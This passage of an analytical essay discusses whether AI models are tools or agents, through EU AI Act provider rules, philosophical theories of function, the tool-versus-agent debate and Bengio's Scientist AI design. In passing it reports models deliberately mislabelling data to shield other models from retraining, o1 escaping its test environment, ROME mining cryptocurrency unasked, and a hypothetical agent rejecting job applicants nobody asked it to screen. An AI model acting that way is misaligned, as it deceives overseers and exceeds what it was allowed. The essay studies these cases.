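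The definition also limits the evidence of the provider's intention to the instructions for use, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. A private plan does not count, and neither does a use that customers discover, unless the provider starts to describe or promote it. The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour. Intended purpose in the Act is close to proper use in Houkes and Vermaas, where recognized designers establish a use by communicating it.

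According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates AI systems based on their risks and general-purpose models based on their capabilities. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many systems. The law firm Freshfields explains that a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

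The Act defines intended purpose only for systems, so a bare language model has none in this sense. Its developer could not avoid the rules for general-purpose models by arguing that the model was built only to predict text, because the Act defines these models by what they can do.

The Act does not settle who is responsible after someone modifies a model, according to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The European Commission addressed this in guidelines in 2025. Under these, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original:

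$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{original}}$$

The threshold measures how much computation went into a change, which can differ greatly from how much the change mattered. The training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation used to pre-train GPT-3. If another company had done that training, it would have fallen far below the threshold, even though the training changed what the model did with a request. But a company could pass the threshold by training a model on much more ordinary text without giving it a new purpose.

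### When someone else changes the purpose

For systems, the Act relies on purpose. Under *Article 25*, in the European Commission's online copy, a company takes on the duties of a provider if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk and the system becomes high-risk as a result. The same happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. The original provider is then no longer responsible as that system's provider, but must help the new provider comply.

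The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, revised this article. It kept the basic rule and spelled out how the original provider must help the new one. The original provider has to supply technical documentation, warn of known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

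The same regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 25, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For the uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as recruitment, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin is mostly exempt until someone significantly changes its design. This test is closer to re-optimization than to stated purpose.

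### A chat system that screens job applicants

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a company that builds a recruiting tool on a general chat system. With a few more tools, the result would be an agent. Once the postponed rules apply, the responsibilities would shift as follows:

1. A developer trains a language model and offers it to other companies. The developer has to follow the rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025.
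2. The developer adds a chat interface and sells the product as an assistant. Suppose that its instructions, contracts and advertising all clearly exclude hiring decisions, along with the other high-risk uses. The assistant is then a general-purpose system and is not high-risk.
3. A staffing agency licenses the assistant and writes a program around it. The program sends the model a job description and a batch of CVs, with a prepared prompt, and the model returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The agency then adds an agent loop, so that the model can also open applications in an inbox and write to the candidates.
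4. Filtering job applicants is a high-risk use, so the agency has changed the system's intended purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system. It has to show that the system meets requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy.
5. The developer is no longer the provider of this particular system. Because it ruled out high-risk uses, it doesn't have to give the agency its documentation either.

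Nobody changed the model's weights after the first step. Schnurr stresses that the legal trigger is the new purpose, not a technical change. The agency would have become a provider at step 3 even without the agent loop, because a tool that only returns a shortlist already filters applicants. Under a strict re-optimization criterion, by contrast, a prompt and a program might not give the model any new function.

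The agency could not avoid this result by having an employee approve every rejection. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, human involvement does not affect a system's classification, because it does not change the system's purpose. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply once a system is classified as high-risk.

The example depends heavily on step 2. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a provider as intending high-risk uses if it presents its system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. DLA Piper (2026) thinks this standard may be hard to meet, since many providers of general-purpose AI mention human resources or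 recruitment in their marketing. An office agent for all kinds of work, such as Cowork, could easily come under this rule unless its maker consistently excluded high-risk uses.

If the developer had advertised its assistant this way, the assistant would have been high-risk before the agency adopted it. The rule about changed purposes covers only systems that were not already high-risk, so the agency would not have taken over the provider's duties merely by using the assistant for hiring. It could still have taken them over by selling the assistant under its own name or substantially modifying it. A vague statement of purpose can therefore leave the original developer with more responsibility than a narrow statement would.

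The Commission published the guidelines as a draft in May 2026, and they are not binding. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) gives 23 July as the deadline for comments. The Commission is also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, so the treatment of cases like the agency's may still change.

Applying these rules to a model from Hugging Face would be harder. If the agency had started from a fifth-generation descendant of an open model, it would generally need a written agreement with the supplier about the information and technical help it needs. Article 25 exempts free, open-source components from this requirement, but not general-purpose models. The supplier might be a hobbyist who knows little about the original training and published the model with an automatically generated model card.

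### Changes after approval

A change to a high-risk system that has passed its assessment can require a new assessment. Under the Act, a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Schnurr gives the example of a retailer whose system ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's human resources department starts using the system to decide on promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. This is probably a substantial modification, because both the purpose and the risks have changed.

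Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the system for all its vacancies, retrain it every year on recent applications, or lower the score a candidate needs to be shortlisted. The vendor might replace the language model with a newer one. Any of these changes could affect who gets a job, and several together could make the system very different from the one the vendor assessed, even if no single change clearly gave it a new purpose.

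A change that the vendor anticipated and assessed at the start is not a substantial modification, so the more broadly the vendor described and assessed the system, the more room there is for later changes. General-purpose systems usually have no such assessment to compare a change with, which makes it especially difficult to say when ordinary use has become a new purpose.

### Purposes that nobody chose

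Suppose a company gives all its employees a general assistant, and some people in human resources use it to summarize CVs or compare candidates' degrees and experience, but still rank the candidates themselves. Schnurr thinks it is unclear whether this makes the company a provider of a high-risk system. He worries that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risks. He wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in this question, but the uncertainty is real. A lawyer quoted by CEE Legal Matters calls the rule a potential "massive time bomb" because companies might become providers without realizing it.

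An agent can take on a new purpose that not even its user chose. For example, a manager might tell an office agent to clear a crowded inbox. The agent might then find 200 job applications, decide that most are weak, and send polite rejections, even though the developer did not sell it for recruitment and the manager did not ask it to screen anyone. Schnurr argues that the rule about changed purposes is poorly suited to systems whose effective purpose emerges from their own behaviour, because the rule assumes that someone decided to use the system in a new way.

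For one type of harm, lawmakers have stopped relying on intended purpose alone. The European Union's 2026 amendments ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, covers systems whose providers intend this use. It also covers systems that lack reasonable safeguards if their design, training or capabilities make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result. A provider therefore cannot defend a system merely by showing that it was built for something else.

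## Does a changed function defeat the argument from design intent?

If a system has acquired another function since its makers built it, the argument from design intent relies on outdated information. Theories of function disagree about when that has happened, so it helps to apply them to the same cases before testing the argument.

### Has acting become a function of these models?

A model and an agent loop together are clearly for acting, because somebody wrote the loop so that the two would complete tasks. The model alone is harder to judge, and it is usually what people mean when they call a system "just a text predictor". The verdicts in the table are therefore about whether choosing actions for a program to carry out has become one of the model's own functions.

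| Case | Neander | Houkes and Vermaas | Baker | Millikan | Preston | Grzankowski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-540B, run unchanged in ReAct | Yes | Yes | No | No | System function only | No |
| Codex and InstructGPT, without a loop | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 in the Claude Code prototype | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably, as a derived function | System function; proper function unclear | Unclear |
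| Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and Cowork | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both | Probably |
| AgentFounder, Youtu-LLM and ROME | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a derived function | System function; proper function doubtful at first | Yes |
| A chat assistant that a staffing agency turns into a recruiting agent | Yes | Yes | No | No | System function only | No |

Codex and InstructGPT had both acquired new functions, but acting was not one of them, because OpenAI's researchers ran neither model in a loop. So even if a model is no longer just for predicting text, it may not be for acting.

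The theories disagree most about PaLM, which nobody retrained. For Neander, Yao and colleagues' choice of the model for acting was enough to give it that function. Houkes and Vermaas also require a plan that people can justify and pass on, and the ReAct paper supplied one, with test results. Baker looks to the producer's intentions, and Google had finished PaLM before anyone put it in the loop. On Millikan's theory, the researchers' intention gave a purpose to the loop and the worked examples, which they made, but not to PaLM, because nobody had produced PaLM for its success at acting. Preston would treat PaLM like a plate used under a potted plant. For Grzankowski and colleagues, it is like WD-40, useful for something its makers never improved it for.

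The same conclusions apply to the staffing agency's assistant as to PaLM, for the same reasons. The assistant's case matters more in practice, because companies commonly build agents on models they did not train and cannot change.

Baker's "no" is less restrictive than it looks because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her view, a new thing can come into existence when an old one enters the right circumstances. For example, an octagonal piece of metal becomes the material of a traffic sign when someone who understands traffic signs paints it for that purpose, in a place with the relevant laws. By the same reasoning, Yao and colleagues made a new artifact out of PaLM and a short program. The new artifact was for acting, while PaLM kept whatever function Google had given it. So even on a theory that strongly favours makers, Google's purpose for PaLM does not determine what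 the whole system is for.

The uncertainty about Sonnet 3.5 is factual. Anthropic probably meant its models to use tools, but it has not disclosed whether, or how much, it trained this one to use them well.

Preston's theory gives an odd result for the three purpose-built agents. She requires a history of copying for a proper function and does not accept a maker's intention as a substitute, so acting might not yet be the proper function of a new model that its developers trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of agent records. She could reply that AgentFounder copies earlier research agents, which people kept building because they worked. Otherwise, the odd result comes more from how her theory treats new inventions than from anything about these models.

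### Built to predict text, so not an agent

The broadest claim about what language models are is that they are just next-token predictors, the view for which Grzankowski and colleagues cite Murray Shanahan. A more careful version appears in Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Yoshua Bengio is one of the founders of modern machine learning, and the paper proposes a powerful AI system that would not be an agent. It divides agency into three components, each a matter of degree:

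- **Affordances** are the actions open to a system and how much freedom it has in choosing among them.
- **Goal-directedness** is a preference for one outcome over another when all else is equal.
- **Intelligence** is the ability to acquire knowledge and use it in reasoning.

A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program trained only to give accurate probabilities that a picture shows a cat or a dog isn't goal-directed, because it has no such preference. It would have one if its developers counted mistakes about cats twice as heavily. Bengio and colleagues conclude that a language model trained only to match the distribution of human text has no goals in this sense, though instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback typically give it some.

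The broad claim assumes that a system's first training settles what kind of thing it is, and functions acquired later cast doubt on that assumption. Opus 4.5 went through a great deal of training after it learned to predict text, and anyone defending the claim would have to explain why none of that later training affects what kind of thing the model is. Bengio and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting their claim to models that have had no such training.

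A defender can also answer that a thing can change its function and still be the same kind of thing. The psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that if people used every flatiron in the world as a doorstop, we would still call them flatirons. In experiments, people also call something a chair if it looks like one, even when they learn that its maker meant it as a plant stand. A language model in an agent loop is likewise still a language model, but this helps the argument only if nothing can be both a language model and an agent. Bloom's own theory also gives the defender little support in the later cases, because he held that we classify an artifact by inferring what kind of thing its maker successfully intended to make, and AgentFounder's makers intended to make an agent.

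A better objection to using acquired functions in this debate is that a thing can have a function without having goals. A mousetrap is for catching mice, but it has no goals. A changed function does remove a bad reason for denying that a model is an agent. But if "agent" means something with goals of its own, even a unanimous row of "yes" in the table would not be a good reason to think the model is one.

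Researchers have to study a model to find out whether it has goals. The criterion that Bengio and colleagues use suggests looking for a difference in behaviour that depends only on the outcome. The labelling test of Lynch and colleagues comes close to showing such a difference, because Claude Opus 4.8 made far more errors when correct labels would help to train away ethical refusals. This looks like a preference about what happens to other models. On the simulator view, though, the model could have been writing as a character with that preference, and the labels alone cannot rule this out.

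### Does agency belong to the model at all?

Some sociologists and anthropologists think that everyone in this dispute is wrong to look for agency in the system itself. Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* that agency depends on how people treat a system in a particular social setting, and is not a property that an individual system has more or less of. In one experiment they cite, people talked with the same kind of chatbot, but only some of them regarded it as an agent.

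Timaite and Castelle take their account of agency from the anthropologists Enfield and Kockelman, who describe it along two dimensions, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the ability to control behaviour, compose it for a purpose and anticipate how others will react. Accountability covers being open to praise or blame and having a right or a duty to act. They compared six influential definitions of AI agents from the 1990s with this list. All six included control and composition, but only one, by the multi-agent researcher Cristiano Castelfranchi, included anticipation or any kind of accountability.

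They doubt that current AI agents have much agency in this fuller sense. They ask, for instance, whether anyone would give an AI agent a present and expect one in return. A model that does not learn from its conversations also gains nothing from praise or blame.

If they are right, the "yes" cells in the table do not make any model an agent, because a function is not a social standing. But their view undermines the argument from design intent just as much. If agency depends on the arrangement around a model, the makers' purpose for the model cannot show that the arrangement lacks agency. The same weights could be part of an agent in one office, where staff treat the system as answerable for a task, and only a writing aid in another.

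David Chalmers suggested assessing the systems that GPT-3 drives, which consist of a model and whatever runs it. Timaite and Castelle's arrangement also includes people and institutions. Analyzing this wider arrangement is useful for deciding who must answer for an outcome, but less useful for predicting one. A wolf hunts whether or not anyone can hold it to account, and Cowork can delete a folder whether or not the office regards it as an agent. Timaite and Castelle call agency meaningless without accountability. That seems too strong, because people also use "agency" to describe what a system does.

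### Built as a tool, so it will not pursue goals

Predictions about behaviour are a separate matter. The best-known prediction based on design concerns "tool AI". Karnofsky (2012) argued for it in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, when he was co-head of GiveWell, an organization that evaluates charities. He thought the Singularity Institute, a charity that warned about the dangers of very advanced AI, had wrongly assumed that such a system would act on the world to maximize some quantity.

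His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. If the user dislikes the route, Google Maps has no reason to trick them into taking it. Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as a difference in one instruction. Both begin by calculating the action that maximizes some quantity $P$, given a fixed set of data $D$:

$$A^* = \arg\max_{A} P(A \mid D)$$

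A tool then explains $A^*$ to the user, along with its likely effects and some alternatives, whereas an agent carries out $A^*$. Karnofsky thought it was a category error to say the tool "wants" anything, and he saw no reason to expect it to be deceptive. Nearly all existing software could run as a tool, so he expected advanced AI to do so by default.

He knew that people could turn a tool into an agent. IBM's Watson answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which he called an "agent mode", but it could just as well have displayed its best answers with a score for each. When others objected that people would build agents to get ahead of their rivals, he replied that the remedy was security to stop them from launching unsafe ones. His argument therefore relied on a prediction that people would mostly leave the second instruction as it was, not on the strict premise that a thing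 can never do what it was not built for.

Acquired functions threaten that prediction. An agent loop lets a model carry out an action instead of only explaining it, and someone can add the loop from outside, without help from the model's developer. Anthropic made this change with its own chat model, and the result became a product.

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gave two reasons in 2016 to expect such changes. The economic reason is that people usually want a result rather than advice about how to get it. Drivers would rather be at their destination than know the way there. Human approval also limits how much a faster machine can help. Suppose a person's checks take up a share $h$ of the time a process needs, and a machine does the rest $s$ times faster than before. Then the whole process speeds up by a factor of

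$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

However large $s$ becomes, this never exceeds $1/h$. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, the firm can at most double its speed while the overseer remains. People may also stop adding much to the quality of the decisions. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, the human players at first chose most of the moves. They left more and more to the program, until human errors as trivial as clicking on the wrong square decided games.

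Gwern's other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which experiments to run will learn more from the same resources. An agent can also do anything a tool can, by only communicating, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when it should not act.

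The economic argument fits the history of Claude Code and Cowork well. People put up with using a terminal so that Claude would sort their files rather than explain how to do it. The evidence for the other argument is more mixed. Agents are now the most capable systems, but developers still begin by training a model to predict a fixed body of text, which involves no action. They mostly turned tools into agents instead of replacing them with systems that learned by acting from the start.

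Another reply is that a good tool may itself recommend being turned into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* supposes that someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. One of those resources is the AI, which may be better at the work than anything else its owner has, so the best plan may be to put the AI in charge. A user who followed this advice would turn the tool into an agent, even if the tool had no goals.

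*can we evaluate the tool versus agent agi prediction* summarizes a reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, who argued that tool AI would not be trivial to build and was not obviously how people would or should develop advanced AI. Karnofsky later moved closer to his critics. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled thinking that the distinction between tools and agents might explain why so few experts worried about advanced AI. He then met more of these experts and found no such argument behind their lack of interest. His longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, adds that with reinforcement learning, it might be much easier and faster to build an effective agent than an effective tool. Deep learning also made it very hard to see how a system reaches its answers, and his tool was supposed to explain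 them. He still thought the tool approach had some potential.

The best defence of Karnofsky's original case is that it compared tools with agents. He argued that a tool would be safer, and nothing in the later history refutes that. An assistant that only describes how to clear a folder, for example, cannot delete the wrong file. But the expectation that systems built as tools would remain tools was wrong.

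Intending to build a tool may also not be enough to get one. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that engineers cannot make an AI docile just by wanting it to be, because training for effectiveness tends to produce more driven behaviour. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This is stronger evidence of unexpected initiative on an assigned task than of goals beyond the task. ROME's cryptocurrency mining is harder to explain this way, since it did not help with any assignment.

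### Scientist AI and the people who might convert it

Bengio and colleagues rely on a different kind of design. They call their proposed system Scientist AI, and they mean to prevent goals from arising in training, so that its safety would not depend only on what it does with its answers. It has two parts. A world model proposes theories that explain the available data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate how probable an answer is. They describe the calculation in words, and in symbols it comes to this:

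$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_{T} P(Y \mid X, T)\, P(T \mid D), \qquad P(T \mid D) \propto P(D \mid T)\, 2^{-\ell(T)}$$

Here $X$ is a question, $Y$ a possible answer, $D$ the data and $T$ a theory whose description takes $\ell(T)$ bits. Every theory contributes to the answer, and theories that are short and fit the data count for more. Suppose two theories are equally probable, and one gives a proposed action an 80% chance of causing serious harm while the other gives it none. The system should output 40%. An ordinary network might rely on only the second theory and output zero.

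The theories are about the world, not just text. If the data contain the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", an ordinary language model learns that people write such things. Scientist AI would treat the fact that someone wrote it as an observation with several possible causes, such as the sentence being true or the writer's motives.

Several features are supposed to keep goals out:

- Nothing that happens in the world because of an answer affects training.
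- Each properly posed question has one correct probability, so the system has no room to choose an answer for its effects.
- Users can ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer, which prevents self-fulfilling predictions.
- The system keeps no memory from one question to the next.
- A theory with a hidden agenda needs a longer description. Ten extra bits make it $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times less probable at the outset.

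This is a much more specific appeal to design than "it was only trained to predict". Bengio and colleagues distrust that broader claim because they think a model that imitates human writing also imitates people who have goals, including self-preservation. For this reason, they plan to eventually train the system from scratch.

They also say that their design would not prevent conversion into an agent. A user could do this on purpose or by accident, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve a goal and having an outside program carry out the answers. Feeding the answers and new observations back in would supply the missing memory. This is essentially what Yao and colleagues did with PaLM. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about ordinary base models, which they think have no goals of their own but can pursue one written into the prompt.

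Bengio and colleagues propose a second copy of Scientist AI as a technical safeguard. It estimates the risk of each question or answer and blocks any whose risk is above a set threshold. But the safeguard is part of the program around the model, so someone who obtained the weights could leave it out. They acknowledge that technical measures alone cannot remove these risks, and they also call for laws, incentives and international treaties. They even suggest that a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with its safeguards attached, would be a good starting point for people who insist on building agents.

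Later work plans for this use. The abstract of Bengio's *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) says that explicit scaffolding supplies any agency the system needs, and that the guarantees do not rule out using the predictor inside an agent. *AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which the scaffolding proposes installing a software patch and the predictor forecasts the consequences. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), which describes the programme from outside, says that the scaffolding's choices should follow criteria that people have written down in advance and can audit.

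An acquired function therefore does not refute this version of the argument, which is only about the predictor, not every system that contains it. If the training works as intended, people who build an agent this way will at least know where its goals come from. They can read the goal in the prompt and limit what the loop may do. With Opus 4, by contrast, some of what drove the behaviour seems to have come from stories in the training data, where nobody had thought to look. It is still unclear whether the training would work as intended, and Bengio and colleagues themselves ask for more research on how goals might emerge.

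### Origin as definition and origin as evidence

A single clear case of a changed function refutes the claim that a system's first purpose defines what it is, whatever happens later. A weaker claim treats the system's origin only as evidence that some behaviour is more likely. A changed function does not refute this claim, but it adds other evidence to consider.

The second use can be put in symbols. Let $B$ be some behaviour, $O$ the system's origin and $N$ everything that has happened since, including later training and the program that now runs it. Origin is still useful evidence if

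$$P(B \mid O, N) \neq P(B \mid N)$$

Knowing the origin changes the prediction even for someone who already knows every later change. Tice and colleagues tested almost exactly this and found that origin still made a difference after identical post-training. Origin probably matters most in situations the later training did not cover, as the failures of chat-based safety training suggest.

"Origin" can mean what the makers wanted or what they actually trained the model on, and the training is usually better evidence. What a maker wants affects the weights only through what the maker does. If $I$ is the makers' intention and $R$ is a full record of the training, we should expect

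$$P(B \mid I, R) \approx P(B \mid R)$$

Codex's tendency to add bugs to files that already had them came from its training, not from OpenAI's purpose. Training and purpose also differed for Opus 4, which Anthropic promoted for agent work even though its safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chat.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Steven Vogel makes a related point about artifacts in general. Every builder relies on processes they did not design and do not fully understand, so there is always a gap between what they intend to make and what results. This gap is usually small for a carpenter, but it is very large for a network in which an automatic procedure adjusted hundreds of billions of parameters, so the builder's intentions are correspondingly weak evidence of how the network will behave.

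Companies seldom publish their training records, so most outsiders can only use the stated purpose as a substitute, with caution. A company that says it is building a coding agent has probably trained its model on a lot of code, even if it will not say how much.

A model's origin can also be evidence for the opposite of the usual conclusion, as it was for Opus 4. *AI Safety* suggests that models may have picked up human drives by learning to continue human writing. This could explain why some of them break safety rules to protect other AIs, even though doing so doesn't advance the goal a user gave them.

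### Not made for this use, so not the maker's fault

A developer could also argue that it isn't to blame for harm an agent causes, because it made a chat assistant and somebody else turned that into an agent. The EU's AI Act contains a limited form of this argument in its rule about changed purposes, and Houkes's example of leaded fuel also supports it.

Makers often adopt uses that began with their customers, as Anthropic did when it launched Cowork. This threatens the argument's premise that the new use belongs to somebody else. Once the maker adopts the use, it is the maker's own on any theory that bases function on makers' intentions. Millikan's theory goes further. If a company keeps selling a model largely because customers run it in agents, acting becomes one of the model's functions, even if the terms of service describe it as a chat assistant. A company that says "We did not make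 it for that" may therefore be right about the first version but wrong about the one it now sells.

The best reply is that the maker has not always adopted the use. In the recruiting example, the developer had ruled out use in hiring decisions, so it would be unfair to treat the staffing agency's purpose as the developer's.

But manufacturers can be responsible for foreseeable uses of a product that are not part of its function. Chairs are for sitting on, but everyone knows that people also stand on them to change light bulbs, so a manufacturer has no excuse if its chairs collapse under a standing adult. The AI Act's category of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" reflects the same idea. Any developer can now foresee that customers will connect a capable chat model to tools, whether or not acting is one of the model's functions.

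Timaite and Castelle warn of a different way to avoid blame, "agency washing", in which a company presents its product as an agent so that failures seem to be the product's own. They do not expect courts to treat AI systems as legal persons soon, and they cite research in which people who saw a robot cause harm tended to look for a human to blame. They favour licensing, under which regulators would allow a system to act only in a certain area and would decide in advance who is responsible for it. California has already granted and withdrawn permission for self-driving cars this way.

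A company cannot easily excuse itself by claiming both that its model acted on its own and that the model was only a text predictor that a customer misused. Timaite and Castelle's view of agency is useful here because it draws attention to the people involved, including those who wrote the loop, chose its permissions and decided that nobody needed to check the results.

Because a model's origin is evidence of how it will behave, its original developer has a responsibility that does not depend on the model's function. The staffing agency can test the assistant, but only the developer knows what text the model learned from and which situations its safety training left out. Yet the AI Act does not require this developer to share its documentation, so the company responsible for the recruiting agent may lack some of the best evidence about how it will behave.
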